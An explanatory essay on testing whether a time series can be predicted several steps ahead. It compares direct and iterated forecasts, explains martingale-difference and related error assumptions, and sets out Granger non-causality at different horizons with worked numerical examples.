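# Testing whether a series can be predicted h steps ahead: direct forecasts, iterated forecasts and the martingale-difference assumption

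## What does it mean to predict a series h steps ahead, and what are the two ways of doing it?

A time series is a sequence of values of one quantity at successive dates, such as the monthly unemployment rate or the yearly return on a stock index. Predicting the series h steps ahead means using what we can observe now to say what its value will be h periods from now, where h is called the horizon. Researchers in economics and finance test for h-step-ahead predictability to find out whether a variable observed today, called the predictor, helps at all with this forecast. They have run these tests on stock returns, interest rates, inflation and exchange rates.

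Forecasters can build the forecast, and with it the test, in two ways. They can regress the value h periods ahead on today's predictor, which gives a direct forecast, or estimate a one-step model and apply it h times, which gives an iterated forecast. Both methods are still in use. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2004), in *A Comparison of Direct and Iterated Multistep AR Methods*, trace the case for the direct method back at least to work by Cox in 1961.

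### The information and the forecast

The information set at date t, written I(t), is everything the forecaster can observe up to and including that date, which means the past of the series itself and of any other variables. A forecast for a given date can change as the information set grows. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), 32 forecasters put US economic growth in the fourth quarter at an annual rate of 2.3 percent. Three months earlier, the panel had put growth in that same quarter at 1.6 percent. By the later survey, the forecasters had three more months of data, and the horizon had shrunk from two quarters to one. Jacobs (2026), in *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, found that news about the unemployment rate and the three-month Treasury bill rate matters most when professionals update their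 short-term forecasts.

Even with I(t) in hand the future value is uncertain, so the forecaster has to pick one number out of a range of possible ones. The usual yardstick is the expected squared error. By that yardstick, as Hansen (2012), in *Advanced Time Series and Forecasting Lecture 1 Forecasting*, sets out, the best forecast is the conditional expectation E[y(t+h) | I(t)], the average of the values y(t+h) could take, weighted by their probabilities given I(t). To see why, take any candidate forecast f and split its expected squared error in two:

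E[(y(t+h) − f)² | I(t)] = variance of y(t+h) given I(t) + (E[y(t+h) | I(t)] − f)²

The first term does not depend on f. The second is zero when f equals the conditional expectation and positive otherwise.

Forecasters don't know the true conditional expectation, so in practice they approximate it with a linear function of a few variables. They estimate the coefficients by least squares, which means choosing the ones that minimize the sum of squared errors in past data. Hansen stresses that the linear form remains an approximation even if the forecaster assumes it is exact.

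### Two targets

The outcome to be predicted can be a single future value, y(t+h), such as the unemployment rate six months from now or growth in the fourth quarter. Macroeconomic forecasters mostly want this. It can also be the sum of the next h values, y(t+1) + y(t+2) + … + y(t+h), which is the natural target for asset returns. If y is a log return (the logarithm of the ratio of an investment's final value to its initial value), the log return over five years is the sum of the five yearly ones, and an investor who plans to hold for five years cares about that sum. Xu, in *Testing for Multiple-Horizon Predictability*, gives the example of an investor with monthly data who adjusts a portfolio only once a quarter or once a year, so that h is 3 or 12.

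The division between the two fields is loose. Many macroeconomic series, such as the level of output, drift upwards without returning to a fixed average, so forecasters model their changes instead. The change over h periods is the sum of h one-period changes, so a forecast of cumulative growth has the second kind of target even though it concerns a single future level. Hansen (2012), in *Time Series and Forecasting Lecture 3 Forecast Intervals, Multi-Step Forecasting*, advises forecasters to decide which target to report before they choose a regression.

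### The working model

Most of the theory of these tests starts from two equations:

y(t) = mu + beta x(t−1) + u(t)

x(t) = rho x(t−1) + v(t)

The first equation is a predictive regression, which relates an outcome y to a predictor x observed earlier. Here y might be the monthly return on stocks and x the ratio of dividends to prices. The constant mu is the average of y, and beta, the one-step slope, is the amount by which the expected outcome rises when last period's predictor was one unit higher. The second equation describes the predictor, measured from its average, as an autoregression of order one, or AR(1): each value is a fixed fraction rho of the previous value plus a new shock. If rho is 0.95, about 54 percent of a shock to x remains after 12 periods; if rho is 0.5, almost nothing remains. The predictor keeps returning to its average only if rho lies between −1 and 1.

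The errors u(t) and v(t) are what could not be predicted from the past, a phrase with several exact meanings that the next section separates. The two errors may well be correlated at the same date. For instance, a jump in stock prices both raises the return and lowers the dividend-price ratio.

Now carry the model forward. At h = 2 the first equation reads y(t+2) = mu + beta x(t+1) + u(t+2). The forecaster at date t has not seen x(t+1), but the second equation gives it as rho x(t) + v(t+1). Substituting,

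y(t+2) = mu + beta rho x(t) + [beta v(t+1) + u(t+2)]

Everything in the square brackets arises after date t and has an expected value of zero, so the best forecast is mu + beta rho x(t). Each further step repeats the substitution and multiplies the slope by rho once more. For the single value h steps ahead the slope is therefore

beta rho^(h−1)

For the sum, add up the slopes for one step, two steps and so on to h. This gives beta (1 + rho + rho² + … + rho^(h−1)), a geometric series whose total is

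beta (1 − rho^h) / (1 − rho)

This second expression is the long-horizon slope. Take beta = 0.02 and rho = 0.95, plausible orders of magnitude for monthly data and a slow-moving predictor:

| Horizon h | Slope for the single value y(t+h) | Slope for the sum of the next h values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.057 |
| 12 | 0.011 | 0.184 |
| 60 | 0.001 | 0.382 |

As the horizon grows, the slope for a single later month shrinks, while the slope for the running total rises towards beta/(1 − rho), which is 0.4 here. Both slopes come from the same beta and rho, so in this model the twelve-month slope of about 0.18 contains no additional predictability, although it is much larger than the one-month slope of 0.02.

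Cochrane, in *Expected Returns in the Time Series and Cross Section*, illustrates this with the weather. In spring the temperature in Chicago rises by about a third of a degree a day, which explains hardly any of the change from one day to the next but almost all of the rise from January to July. Predictability also grows with the horizon in his regressions of US stock returns on the dividend-price ratio over 1947–1996. The estimated slope is 5.3 for one-year returns, 10 for two years, 15 for three and 33 for five, and the share of the variation in returns that the regression explains climbs from 15 to 60 percent. He puts rho at around 0.9 in yearly data. With that value and the one-year slope, the formula gives 10.1, 14.4 and 21.7, which is close to the regression slope at two and three years but well below it at five. Some of the gap could come from compounding, because these are ordinary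 returns and only log returns add up exactly. The methods also differ, since Cochrane ran a separate regression at each horizon, whereas the formula extends a one-year model.

### Direct and iterated forecasts

The difference is easiest to see in a series that predicts itself. Suppose y has an average of zero and follows an AR(1), y(t+1) = a y(t) + u(t+1). The substitution used above gives

y(t+2) = a² y(t) + [a u(t+1) + u(t+2)]

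so the true two-step slope is a². Pitarakis (2023), in *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test*, works through the same case and goes on to three steps, where the slope is the cube.

To make a direct forecast two periods ahead, a forecaster regresses each value in the sample on the value two periods earlier, then multiplies today's value by the estimated slope. This doesn't involve estimating a, the one-step slope. Each further horizon needs its own regression. The iterated forecast needs only one regression, of each value on the one just before it, which gives an estimate of a. Multiplying today's value by this estimate gives a forecast for the next period, and multiplying that forecast by the estimate again gives the forecast for two periods ahead. The two-step forecast is therefore today's value times the square of the estimated a.

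With unlimited data and a correct model, the direct and iterated methods give the same forecast. If a is 0.8, the one-step regression finds 0.8, whose square is 0.64, and the two-step regression also finds 0.64. More generally, McElroy (2015) proved in *When are Direct Multi-step and Iterative Forecasts Identical?* that, for a broad class of linear models, the two forecasts are identical given the whole past of the series and the same parameters. He concludes that when they differ in practice, it is mainly because of how forecasters fit the parameters.

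In a finite sample, the square of the fitted one-step slope generally differs from the fitted two-step slope. Suppose a series whose average is known to be zero has six observations, 3, 2, 2, 1, −1 and −1. The one-step regression uses five pairs. The products of neighbouring values add up to 12 and the squares of the earlier values to 19, so the slope is 12/19, or 0.63, and its square is 0.40. The two-step regression uses four pairs, with products adding up to 5 and squares to 18, so its slope is 0.28. From the last value of −1, the iterated forecast for two periods ahead is −0.40 and the direct forecast is −0.28. Both are valid estimates of the same unknown number, and they differ because chance affects them differently.

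The same thing happens in real data. Cochrane (2007), in *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, estimated the slope of five-year log returns on the log dividend-price ratio both ways, using yearly US data from 1927 to 2004. His one-year slope of 0.097 and his rho estimate of 0.941 together imply a five-year slope of 0.43. The direct regression gave 0.37. Finance writers often call the 0.43 figure the implied slope, and it is the long-horizon counterpart of an iterated forecast.

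More data will close such a gap only if the one-step model is right. Suppose each value depends on the last two, y(t) = 0.5 y(t−1) + 0.3 y(t−2) + u(t), but the forecaster fits an AR(1). As the sample grows, the one-step slope approaches 0.71 and its square, the iterated two-step slope, approaches 0.51, while the direct two-step slope approaches 0.66. A later section discusses which method forecasts better when there is both estimation error and a wrong model.

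Iterating also requires an equation for every variable that enters the forecast. In an example using only past US growth, Hansen estimates next quarter's growth as 1.6 plus 0.30 times this quarter's growth plus 0.16 times last quarter's. With growth of 1.8 percent this quarter and 2.9 percent last quarter, the forecast for next quarter is 2.6 percent, and feeding that back in gives 2.7 percent for the quarter after. When he adds housing starts as a predictor, he has to forecast them too in order to reach the second quarter, so he estimates a vector autoregression (VAR), a model in which each of several series depends on recent values of all of them. In the working model, the equation for x supplies the forecasts of x that iterating needs, and a direct forecaster can leave it out.

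The direct method can't use the most recent predictors in estimation until their outcomes arrive. Someone forecasting 12 months ahead today can pair the predictor from a year ago with today's outcome, but can't yet use any later predictor. For this reason, *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), which compares methods for forecasting how much prices fluctuate, fits its direct regressions only to the latest 1,000 days whose h-step outcomes the forecaster would already have seen.

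### The vocabulary of testing

The null hypothesis, the claim that the data may contradict, is that the predictor is useless (beta = 0). In the working model, this makes both h-step slopes zero at every horizon, so a regression at any horizon can test it. The long-horizon slope is zero only if beta is zero, but the slope for a single value two or more steps ahead is also zero when rho is zero, because a predictor without memory can help forecast only the next period.

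An estimated slope will almost never be exactly zero even when the true one is. At one step, with x measured from its sample average, least squares gives

estimated beta − beta = sum of x(t−1) u(t) / sum of x(t−1)²

The score is the regressor times the error at one date, x(t−1) u(t). The denominator only sets the scale, so whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on the sum of the scores. The standard error estimates the typical size of the estimation error, and it depends on assumptions about how variable the scores are and whether scores at different dates are correlated. They usually are correlated at longer horizons, which causes much of the difficulty of h-step tests.

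The t-statistic is the estimated slope divided by its standard error. Researchers conventionally reject the null when the t-statistic is beyond 1.96 in either direction, which happens about 5 percent of the time when the null is true, in large samples of well-behaved data. The one-year slope in Cochrane's data is 0.097 with a standard error of 0.050, so its t-statistic is 1.94, just under 1.96.

The size of a test is how often it rejects a null that is true. A researcher who uses the 1.96 rule intends a size of 5 percent, but if the standard error is too small, the actual size may be 15 or 20 percent, and the researcher will too often report predictability that does not exist. Power is how often the test rejects a null that is false. It is higher when the true slope is further from zero or the standard error is smaller. If the true slope is two standard errors from zero, a 5 percent test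 with a normally distributed estimate detects it only about 52 percent of the time; at three standard errors, the figure is about 85 percent. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence that a series is unpredictable unless the test had good power.

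## What does it mean for errors to be martingale differences, and what weaker or stronger assumptions are there?

Most of the theory of h-step tests assumes that the errors in the working model are martingale differences, which means that each error has an expected value of zero given a stated set of past information. A martingale is a running total whose expected next value is its present value, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, and martingale differences are the steps of that total. Some results need a stronger assumption, while others need only a weaker one.

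### Four assumptions in order of strength

Suppose that the errors u(t) have a finite variance, the same at every date. The strongest assumption in common use is that they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) with mean zero. Knowing all the other errors then changes nothing about the distribution F of this one:

P(u(t) ≤ a | all other errors) = F(a) for every a and t, and E[u(t)] = 0

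Two-sided mean independence restricts only the average. The other errors, past and future, may reveal how large u(t) is likely to be, but they do not help to predict its value:

E[u(t) | u(s) for all s ≠ t] = 0

Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Local Projection Inference is Simpler and More Robust Than You Think*, build their results on this condition. Martingale differences satisfy the same equation with the future errors left out:

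E[u(t) | u(t−1), u(t−2), …] = 0

White noise errors need only have no correlation across dates:

E[u(t)] = 0, Var[u(t)] = sigma², and Cov[u(t), u(t−k)] = 0 for every k ≠ 0

Each assumption implies the next. If the errors are i.i.d., the other errors carry no information about u(t), so its expected value given all of them is its ordinary mean of zero. The remaining steps use the law of iterated expectations, by which the average of a better-informed forecast, given less information, equals the less-informed forecast. Under two-sided mean independence,

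E[u(t) | past] = E[ E[u(t) | past and future] | past ] = E[0 | past] = 0

so the errors are martingale differences. For martingale differences and any k > 0, u(t−k) belongs to the past and acts as a constant in the inner expectation:

E[u(t) u(t−k)] = E[ u(t−k) E[u(t) | past] ] = 0

The mean is zero by the same averaging, so the errors are white noise.

If the errors are jointly normal, zero correlation implies independence and all four assumptions coincide. They differ for errors with changing variance or nonlinear dependence, which are both common in economic data. Hansen (2022), in *Econometrics*, also considers the special case of martingale differences whose variance given the past is constant. The simplest textbook standard errors require this property, but he sees no reason to expect it in practice.

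### Examples that separate the assumptions

In a GARCH model (generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), the variance of the next error depends on the size of recent ones, so calm and turbulent periods alternate. Let e(t) be i.i.d. with mean zero, variance one and a distribution symmetric around zero, and let

u(t) = √s(t) e(t), with s(t) = omega + alpha u(t−1)² + gamma s(t−1)

These errors are not independent, because the expected value of u(t)² given the past is s(t), which is larger after a large error. But each error is mean independent of all the others, past and future. The variances depend only on squares, so flipping the sign of e(t) at a single date changes the sign of u(t) and leaves every s and every other error the same. Both versions are equally likely. Given all the other errors, u(t) is therefore as likely to take any positive value as the matching negative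 one, so its expected value is zero.

The argument breaks down if the sign of a shock affects later variance. Keep the same e(t), but let

s(t) = omega + alpha (u(t−1) − c)², with c not zero

This u(t) is still a martingale difference, since the past determines s(t) and e(t) has mean zero whatever happened before. Now compare it with the square of the next error. The expected value of u(t+1)² given the errors up to date t is s(t+1), and symmetry makes the average of u(t)³ zero (assuming that it is finite), so

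E[u(t) u(t+1)²] = E[ u(t) (omega + alpha (u(t) − c)²) ] = −2 alpha c Var[u(t)]

This covariance would be zero if u(t) had an expected value of zero given the future. With omega = 0.4, alpha = 0.3 and c = 1, the variance of u(t) is 1 and the covariance is −0.6. A shock of −1 leads to a variance of 1.6 in the next period, and a shock of +1 leads to a variance of 0.4. A large move tomorrow is therefore evidence that today's shock was negative. This matters for h-step tests because they use errors from several dates in the same calculation, though it doesn't help with forecasting.

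Skewed shocks can have a similar effect. Xu (2026), in *Local Projection Based Inference under General Conditions*, considers u(t) = e(t)e(t−1), where e(t) is i.i.d. with mean zero and the average of e(t)³ is not zero. The past doesn't help predict u(t), but the covariance between u(t) and u(t−1)²u(t+1)² is the square of that average.

For white noise that is not a martingale difference, take

u(t) = e(t) + b e(t−1)e(t−2)

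with e(t) i.i.d., mean zero and variance one. Multiplying out u(t)u(t−1) gives four terms:

e(t)e(t−1) + b e(t)e(t−2)e(t−3) + b e(t−1)²e(t−2) + b² e(t−1)e(t−2)²e(t−3)

Each term contains at least one e to the first power, so each averages to zero. The same holds at every longer lag, so the series is uncorrelated with its own past. But a forecaster who knew the earlier values of e would predict b e(t−1)e(t−2) and remove a share b²/(1 + b²) of the variance, or 20 percent if b = 0.5. Past values of u alone also help, because the average of u(t)u(t−1)u(t−2) is b, so the product of the last two values helps to predict the next one. If e is normal and b = 0.5, a regression on that product explains about 9 percent of the variance.

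All-pass processes are another example of this type. They are uncorrelated but, unless they are normal, nonlinearly predictable, as Lanne, Meitz and Saikkonen (2012) discuss in *Testing for Predictability in a Noninvertible ARMA Model*. *Testing the martingale difference hypothesis using martingale difference divergence function* (2023) explains that checking the autocorrelations is therefore not enough to establish that a series is a martingale difference. Lecture notes from the University of California, Riverside (UCR, 2009) show that the usual joint test, which sums the squared autocorrelations, needs a further condition even after adjustment for changing variance. This condition rules out asymmetric volatility models, and the example with c above violates it.

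### Unpredictable from what?

The three counterexamples concern only errors and their own past. A predictive regression also includes other variables, so the relevant condition is E[u(t) | I(t−1)] = 0, where I(t−1) contains at least the past of both y and x. In his chapter *Time Series*, Hansen complains that some economists refer to "the information set at time t" without saying what it contains.

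An error that is unpredictable from a large information set is also unpredictable from any smaller one, by iterated expectations. The converse fails. Suppose the true equation is

y(t) = mu + beta x(t−1) + delta z(t−1) + e(t)

where e(t) is i.i.d. and z is a second predictor, itself i.i.d. and independent of x and e. A researcher who leaves out z works with the error u(t) = delta z(t−1) + e(t). The history of x and y contains nothing about z(t−1), so relative to that history u(t) is a martingale difference, and the one-step test of beta is sound. Anyone who observes z can still predict the error. Adding useful information lowers the expected squared forecast error, as *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) recalls, so u(t) can be a martingale difference for one forecaster and a source of profit for another.

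The same thing can happen among several series that each look unpredictable from their own past. Suppose e(t) is i.i.d., and let one series be e(t) and another e(t−1). Each series is i.i.d., but yesterday's value of the first equals today's value of the second. *Testing the martingale difference hypothesis in high dimension* (2022) raises this problem for the returns of the companies in the S&P 500. Every company's return might pass a test against its own past while the past returns of the others still help to predict it.

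### What a test needs the condition for

The sampling error of the one-step slope depends on the sum of the scores x(t−1)u(t). A test relies on the martingale-difference condition to give this sum three properties.

To begin with, the scores must average to zero, so that least squares is consistent, meaning that the estimate approaches the true slope as the sample grows. The value x(t−1) is in the information set, so

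E[x(t−1) u(t)] = E[ x(t−1) E[u(t) | I(t−1)] ] = 0

The errors can still be correlated with the predictor at the same date.

Consistency fails when a lagged outcome is a regressor and the errors are serially correlated. Let y(t) = a y(t−1) + u(t), with u(t) = r u(t−1) + e(t) and e(t) i.i.d. Last period's outcome contains last period's error, and last period's error helps to predict this one. Write C for the average of y(t)u(t). Then the average of y(t−1)u(t) is rC, because e(t) is independent of y(t−1). Multiplying the equation for y(t) by u(t) and averaging gives C = a r C + Var[u(t)], and therefore

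E[y(t−1) u(t)] = r Var[u(t)] / (1 − a r)

Dividing by the variance of y shows that least squares approaches (a + r)/(1 + a r) instead of a. If a is 0.5 and r is 0.4, the estimate settles at 0.75 however long the sample. The remedy is another lag. Subtracting r times last period's equation from this period's gives

y(t) = (a + r) y(t−1) − a r y(t−2) + e(t)

where the error is again unpredictable from the past.

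A separate predictor does not remove the problem if its shocks are correlated with the errors. Suppose that u(t) = r u(t−1) + e(t), that the predictor is the AR(1) of the working model, and that a one-unit shock to it comes with an average change of k in e(t) at the same date. If the predictor's shocks are i.i.d. and have no other link with e, the estimated slope is too high, in the limit, by

r k (1 − rho²) / (1 − r rho)

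With r = 0.1 and k = −1, the estimate is too low by 0.079 if rho is 0.5, by 0.011 if rho is 0.95 and by 0.002 if rho is 0.99. The formula helps to explain a result used by Pitarakis (2025) in *Serial-Dependence and Persistence Robust Inference in Predictive Regressions*, that least squares is inconsistent here for a stationary predictor but becomes consistent when rho approaches one as the sample grows. A very persistent predictor varies so much that the correlation has little effect on the estimate. But if the true slope is 0.02, the estimate at rho = 0.95 is still too low by about half.

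The test also needs the sum of scores to be approximately normal to justify comparing the t-statistic with 1.96. The elementary central limit theorem requires independent terms, but the scores share a slowly moving predictor. Because x(t−1) is known at date t−1, however, the score is a martingale difference if the error is. Hansen gives a central limit theorem for martingale differences that requires only that the terms are stationary (their joint distribution does not change over time), are ergodic (long-run averages settle at population means) and have a finite variance. If the errors are only white noise, that theorem does not apply. The version for correlated terms requires dependence on the distant past to die out quickly enough and slightly more than a finite variance.

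The last requirement concerns products of scores from different dates. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus all the covariances. For two dates s < t,

E[x(t−1)u(t) x(s−1)u(s)] = E[ x(t−1)x(s−1)u(s) E[u(t) | I(t−1)] ] = 0

so every covariance vanishes, and the squared scores are enough to estimate the variance. Uncorrelated errors do not guarantee this. Imagine a predictor that takes the values +1 and −1 by the toss of a coin and whose effect drifts over time, so that u(t) = g(t) x(t−1), where g(t) is an AR(1) with mean zero and coefficient 0.5, independent of x. The average slope is zero. The errors are also unpredictable from their own past, because past errors do not reveal the latest toss. The score, however, is x(t−1)²g(t) = g(t), which is serially correlated. In large samples, the variance of the sum is three times what the squared scores suggest, and a test with an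 intended size of 5 percent rejects about 26 percent of the time. The martingale-difference condition fails here only relative to the larger information set: anyone who has seen x can work out g(t−1) and predict the next error.

At longer horizons, the score multiplies today's predictor by errors from later dates, and some methods then need two-sided mean independence for their simple standard errors.

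### When the assumption is plausible

In some tests, economic theory implies that the errors are martingale differences, so that assumption is part of the hypothesis being tested. For example, if investors require the same expected return mu in every period and prices reflect all public information, then the return minus mu is a martingale difference relative to that information. Robert Hall argued in 1978 that changes in consumption should also be unpredictable, because people who plan ahead adjust their spending as soon as news arrives. Hansen tests this by regressing quarterly growth in US nondurable consumption on its four previous values. He rejects the hypothesis that all four coefficients are zero, with a p-value of 0.012, and calls the evidence mildly inconsistent with Hall's theory.

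Efficient forecasts also have martingale-difference errors. If the forecast is the conditional expectation of y(t) given I(t−1), its error has mean zero given I(t−1) by construction. A fitted regression has this property only if its equation for the conditional expectation is right, so Xu interprets the assumption as correct specification of the one-step model. White noise errors are much easier to obtain, because the best linear forecast of a stationary series from its whole past always leaves them, as Hansen proves. To treat these errors as martingale differences, a researcher must also assume that no nonlinear forecast would do better.

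In practice the one-step model is rarely guaranteed to be right, partly because it may omit predictors. Giles (2011), in *God made X (the data), man made all the rest*, notes that omitted effects are an easy way to motivate autocorrelated errors in economic data. If the omitted z in the earlier example is persistent instead of i.i.d., with an autocorrelation of 0.9, and accounts for a tenth of the error variance, the errors have an autocorrelation of 0.09. With 20 years of monthly data, the standard error of an estimated autocorrelation is about 0.065, so a 5 percent test would detect this less than a third of the time.

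Too few lags have a similar effect. In the previous section, a forecaster fitted an AR(1) to a series that depended on its last two values with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3. The errors from that regression have a first autocorrelation of −0.21. This correlation can affect standard errors. When Hansen fits only a constant to quarterly US output growth from 1980 to 2017, its standard error is 0.06 if he ignores correlation across dates and 0.09 if he allows for it. With one lag of growth in the model, both figures are 0.08.

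Averaging can make a series predictable when the changes in the underlying quantity are not. Suppose that a log price changes by i.i.d. amounts, and a statistical office publishes the average of two readings in each period. If d(0), d(1), d(2), ... are the successive half-period changes, the published average changes by d(0)/2 + d(1) + d(2)/2 in one period and by d(2)/2 + d(3) + d(4)/2 in the next. Both changes include d(2), so their correlation is one sixth. The correlation is 0.21 with three readings per period and approaches a quarter as the number of readings grows. A researcher who treats the averages as end-of-period prices would find predictable returns that nobody could have earned.

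Data revisions cause a different problem, because the predictor in today's database may not be the number that forecasters saw. Agencies revise figures for output and employment for months or years after the first release. If the revision to x(t−1) draws on information that arrived during period t, it may be correlated with u(t). The error can then be unpredictable from everything known at date t−1 and still be correlated with the regressor, in which case least squares is inconsistent.

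## If a variable cannot predict one step ahead, can it still predict h steps ahead?

A variable that does not help forecast the next value can still help forecast later ones if it works through a third variable. But if nothing predicts the next value, nothing predicts any later value either. Researchers sometimes confuse these two cases because people describe both as a lack of one-step predictability.

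### Three null hypotheses

Let I(t) contain the history of the outcome y, the predictor x and perhaps other series. The no-predictability null is the claim that nothing in I(t) helps to forecast the next value:

E[y(t+1) | I(t)] = mu at every date t

The one-step null for x is weaker. Other variables may predict the next value, but the history of x adds nothing to what they and the history of y already provide:

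E[y(t+1) | I(t)] = E[y(t+1) | I(t) without x]

The h-step null for x is the same statement with y(t+h) in place of y(t+1). Economists call the one-step null for x Granger non-causality, after Clive Granger, who defined it in 1969. The name refers only to prediction, so x can "cause" y in this sense without having any effect on it. Most of the theory uses the best linear forecast instead of the conditional expectation.

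The no-predictability null rules out prediction at every horizon. Under this null, a forecaster at date t+1 will expect y(t+2) to equal mu, whatever has happened by then. Since I(t) is part of I(t+1), the law of iterated expectations gives

E[y(t+2) | I(t)] = E[ E[y(t+2) | I(t+1)] | I(t) ] = E[mu | I(t)] = mu

For a longer horizon, the inner expectation is conditioned on I(t+h−1). The expected sum of the next h values is then h times mu, again whatever the forecaster knows. The argument works only if the null holds at every date and the information set never shrinks.

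This is why a one-step condition can justify an h-step test. If the expected monthly return on stocks is constant, the slope of five-year returns on the dividend-price ratio, or on any other variable investors could observe, must be zero. A reliable rejection of a zero slope at five years is therefore evidence against constant monthly expected returns, even if the monthly slope is not statistically significant.

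A series that cannot be predicted two steps ahead may still be predictable one step ahead. Let y(t) = mu + e(t) + 0.5 e(t−1), where e(t) is i.i.d. with mean zero. Then e(t) accounts for 20 percent of the variance of y(t+1) but does not help predict y(t+2).

### With one predictor, the one-step null is enough

In the working model, the slope for the sum of the next h values is beta (1 − rho^h) / (1 − rho). If rho lies between −1 and 1, then 1 − rho^h and 1 − rho are both positive, so the slope has the same sign as beta and is zero exactly when beta is zero. At rho = −1, the slope would be zero for any even h, whatever beta is, because each high expected value would be followed by an equally low one and the two would cancel. With rho = −0.9, the slope for a two-period sum is only a tenth of beta.

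The slope for the single value, beta rho^(h−1), is also zero when rho = 0 and h is 2 or more. But beta = 0 makes both slopes zero at every horizon, so here the one-step null for x implies the h-step null. The same holds in any linear model where I(t) contains only the histories of y and x, because if x is absent from the one-step equation for y, iterating that equation produces forecasts that use only y's own past.

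### With three variables, the two nulls part

Now add a series z that x predicts and that in turn predicts y:

y(t) = 0.4 z(t−1) + u(t)

z(t) = 0.5 x(t−1) + w(t)

x(t) = v(t)

The errors u, w and v are i.i.d. with mean zero and independent of each other. This is a VAR with one lag in which most coefficients are zero. The best forecast of y(t+1) is 0.4 z(t), and x adds nothing to it. Two steps ahead,

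y(t+2) = 0.4 z(t+1) + u(t+2) = 0.2 x(t) + [0.4 w(t+1) + u(t+2)]

so the best forecast is 0.2 x(t). The two-step effect is the product of the two links, 0.5 × 0.4. If all three errors have a variance of one, z explains about 17 percent of the variance of y one step ahead, and x explains about 3 percent two steps ahead.

At one step, x is redundant because z(t) already reflects the previous period's x. At two steps, the forecaster needs z(t+1), which is not yet known, and x(t) is the best predictor of it. The law of iterated expectations still holds, but the forecast made at t+1 is now 0.4 z(t+1) instead of a constant, and x(t) predicts that forecast. The errors are martingale differences relative to the histories of all three series, so the usual assumption about errors does not exclude this case.

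The one-step null for x also depends on whether the forecaster observes z. Without z, the equation for the next value becomes

y(t+1) = 0.2 x(t−1) + [0.4 w(t) + u(t+1)]

and x predicts one step ahead after all, through its value a period ago. Adding a variable to a one-step regression can thus make x look useless when x is where the signal starts.

### How many horizons must a researcher check?

Because of such chains, Renault and Dufour (1998), in *Short Run and Long Run Causality in Time Series*, defined non-causality separately for each horizon h. They derived the conditions under which it holds up to any given horizon, including an infinite one.

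Suppose we change the example so that z takes three periods to affect y, giving y(t) = 0.4 z(t−3) + u(t). The forecaster already knows the values of z that affect the next three outcomes, so x(t) only starts to help with predicting the fourth.

Alternatively, x may work through two series with opposite effects:

y(t) = 0.4 z1(t−1) − 0.4 z2(t−1) + u(t)

z1(t) = 0.8 z1(t−1) + 0.5 x(t−1) + w1(t)

z2(t) = 0.3 z2(t−1) + 0.5 x(t−1) + w2(t)

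The two routes cancel at two steps, since 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. At three steps, more of the effect on z1 remains, which leaves 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.10. Hill (2005), in *Causation Delays and Causal Neutralization for General Horizons*, calls such cancellation "causal neutralization".

| Model | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One route, z acts after one period | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
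| One route, z acts after three periods | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Two routes that cancel at two steps | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

*Coefficient on x(t) in the best forecast of y(t+h)*

In a VAR with m series and p lags, only horizons 1 to (m − 2)p + 1 need to be checked, because if x fails to predict y at all of them, it fails at every horizon. *Short run and long run causality in time series* (Dufour, Pelletier and Renault, 2006), a companion paper on testing, takes this bound from the 1998 theory. With two series the bound is 1, which agrees with the argument above. For the three models in the table it is 2, 4 and 3, and in each, x first helps predict y at exactly that horizon.

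The one-lag case has a short proof. The coefficients form an m-by-m matrix A, and the h-step coefficients are the entries of A^h. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, every power of A is a weighted sum of the identity matrix and A, A², …, A^(m−1). The entry that links y to x is zero in the identity matrix, so if it is also zero in the first m − 1 powers, it is zero in all of them. The formula also gives m − 1 for p = 1.

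One-step tests can sometimes rule out prediction at every horizon. Hill, following the 1998 theory, points out that a delayed effect requires a chain of one-step links. If x predicts neither y nor any other series one step ahead, or if neither x nor any of the intermediate series predicts y one step ahead, then x does not predict y at any horizon. Triacca, Damette and Giovannelli, in *A Test of Sufficient Condition for Infinite-step Granger Noncausality*, also test a sufficient condition for non-causality at all horizons, using only linear restrictions and standard F statistics. Rejecting a sufficient condition does not show that x predicts y at some horizon, because effects along different routes may cancel.

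### Why a test on the one-step coefficients can break down

To test the two-step null for x with an iterated approach, a researcher would estimate the VAR and ask whether the implied two-step effect is zero. In a one-lag VAR with three series, write a(yz) for the coefficient on z in the equation for y, and so on. The effect of x(t) on y(t+2) is

a(yy) a(yx) + a(yx) a(xx) + a(yz) a(zx)

Under the one-step null, a(yx) is zero, so only the last product remains. The two-step null is therefore a nonlinear restriction on the one-step coefficients. Longer horizons involve products of more coefficients, and extra lags add terms.

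The standard tool is a Wald test, which for a single restriction squares the estimate and divides by its estimated variance. For one coefficient this is the squared t-statistic, and its 5 percent critical value is 1.96², or 3.84. This value comes from the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. If the estimates of a(yz) and a(zx) are independent, the usual large-sample formula for the variance of their product is

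a(zx)² Var[estimate of a(yz)] + a(yz)² Var[estimate of a(zx)]

This formula works when only one link is present. When both are absent, it gives zero, and the variance the researcher computes is entirely estimation error.

Dufour, Renault and Zinde-Walsh (2013), in *Wald tests when restrictions are locally singular*, work out what happens to the test. Let Z1 and Z2 be the two estimates divided by their standard errors. With both links absent, these are independent standard normal variables in large samples, and the Wald statistic is

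Z1² Z2² / (Z1² + Z2²)

In polar coordinates, with Z1 = r sin φ and Z2 = r cos φ, this equals r² sin²(2φ)/4. The angle φ is uniformly distributed, so sin(2φ) has the same distribution as sin φ, and r sin(2φ) is again standard normal. The statistic therefore behaves like a quarter of a chi-square variable. A test with the 3.84 cutoff rejects about 0.01 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, and it will often fail to detect a chain whose two links are both weak.

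With several restrictions, the test can instead reject too often. They consider the joint null that a² = 0 and ab² = 0 for two numbers a and b. This null is true when a is zero and b is not, but the statistic then grows without limit as the sample grows, so in large enough samples the test almost always rejects. The example is artificial, but they list non-causality at various horizons among the problems where the variance formula can fail in the same way.

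In 1997, Lütkepohl and Burda proposed repairing the test by adding random noise to the estimated coefficients. Hill objects that the amount of noise is arbitrary and that adding it severely reduces the test's power.

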